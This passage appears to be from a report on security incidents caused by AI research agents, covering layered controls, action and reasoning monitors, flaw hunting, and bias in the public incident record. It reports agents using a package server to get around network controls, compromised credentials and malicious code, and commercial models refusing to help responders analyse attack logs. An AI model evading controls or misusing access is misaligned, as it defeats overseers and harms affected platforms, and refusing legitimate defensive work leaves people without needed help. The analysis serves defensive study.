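OpenAI recommends several controls that don't depend on one another. If each of three layers fails in 10% of attacks and the failures are independent, all three fail together in 0.1%. But if 2% of attacks go through a shared service that bypasses every layer, the combined failure rate rises to about 2.1%. OpenAI's package server was such a service, since agents used it to get around network controls that had blocked them. Another layer would have helped little unless it also covered the server.

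**Monitoring.** Claude Code's auto mode reviews an agent's actions before they run. Anthropic checked whether it would have stopped the company's first three incidents. Auto mode would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the research model's. Anthropic's filters against hacking would have stopped all three runs, but the exercise's instructions also trigger them, so testers can't leave them on. Such filters can also obstruct defenders. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that commercial AI models refused when Hugging Face's responders asked them to analyse the attack logs.

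OpenAI says that its current monitoring of models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. Testing a monitor on a known incident probably makes it look better than it is, because the monitor's designers already know what to look for. Alerts also help only if staff act on them. On June 27, OpenAI's staff correctly traced an alert to a test but let the test continue. The company now expects staff to pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is a false alarm. This rule addresses the June failure more directly than a better detector would.

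Human review can work, as it did when the maintainer rejected Mythos 5's malicious code, but there are no figures for how often it does. Asking a person to approve every action would also remove much of the reason for using an agent.

**Finding flaws first.** OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to look for weaknesses in its research systems. Wang and colleagues' experience with BenchJack suggests this won't always be enough, since repeated patching worked well on only four of their ten benchmarks. Böhme and Falk's fuzzing results suggest that defenders can remove most of the flaws an attacker with the same tool would find. For agents, this probably holds only if the defender's model searches at least as well as the models that will later work in the system. Companies also have to repeat the search because, as OpenAI warns, unrelated changes can combine to open a new gap.

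### Selection effects in the public record

The public knows about these incidents because somebody noticed something wrong or searched the logs. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its systems, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realize that its own models were responsible. As OpenAI kept investigating, it also found compromised credentials on four other platforms. Anthropic found its incidents only because it went looking after OpenAI's disclosure.

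This makes the record a biased sample. Suppose that of 100 incidents, 10 destroy data and 90 are quiet misuses of access. If people notice 90% of the destructive ones and 5% of the quiet ones, the public will hear of nine destructive incidents and four or five quiet ones. Destructive incidents would make up about two thirds of the record, though they are only a tenth of all incidents.

The bias also affects the argument over whether the environment or the model is at fault. An incident by definition requires a flaw and an agent that uses it. Every published case therefore includes both an environment failure and a harmful action, so each side can cite it as evidence. To find out whether the flaws or the agents' actions vary more, researchers also need the runs in which an agent reached a flaw and did not use it.

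Searching logs helps find incidents, but it is hard to tell how many remain hidden. Ecologists estimate the size of a hidden population by multiplying the counts from two searches and dividing by the number found in both. Anthropic's first search found three incidents, and its wider one found the same three plus one more. The formula gives 3 × 4 / 3 = 4, which would suggest that none are left if the searches were independent. However, both relied on AI reviewers, so an incident of a kind these reviewers tend to overlook could be missing from both.

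Outside investigators face similar limits. Wijk and colleagues analysed only agents that had taken part in the message board, so they couldn't study why the other tens of thousands hadn't. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They acknowledge that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outside researchers influenced some of their drafting and editing decisions, but they stand by their findings.

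Companies that search their logs and publish what they find may also look worse than companies that do neither. METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. If investigators could also randomly sample uneventful runs, they could begin to estimate how often agents leave flaws alone.
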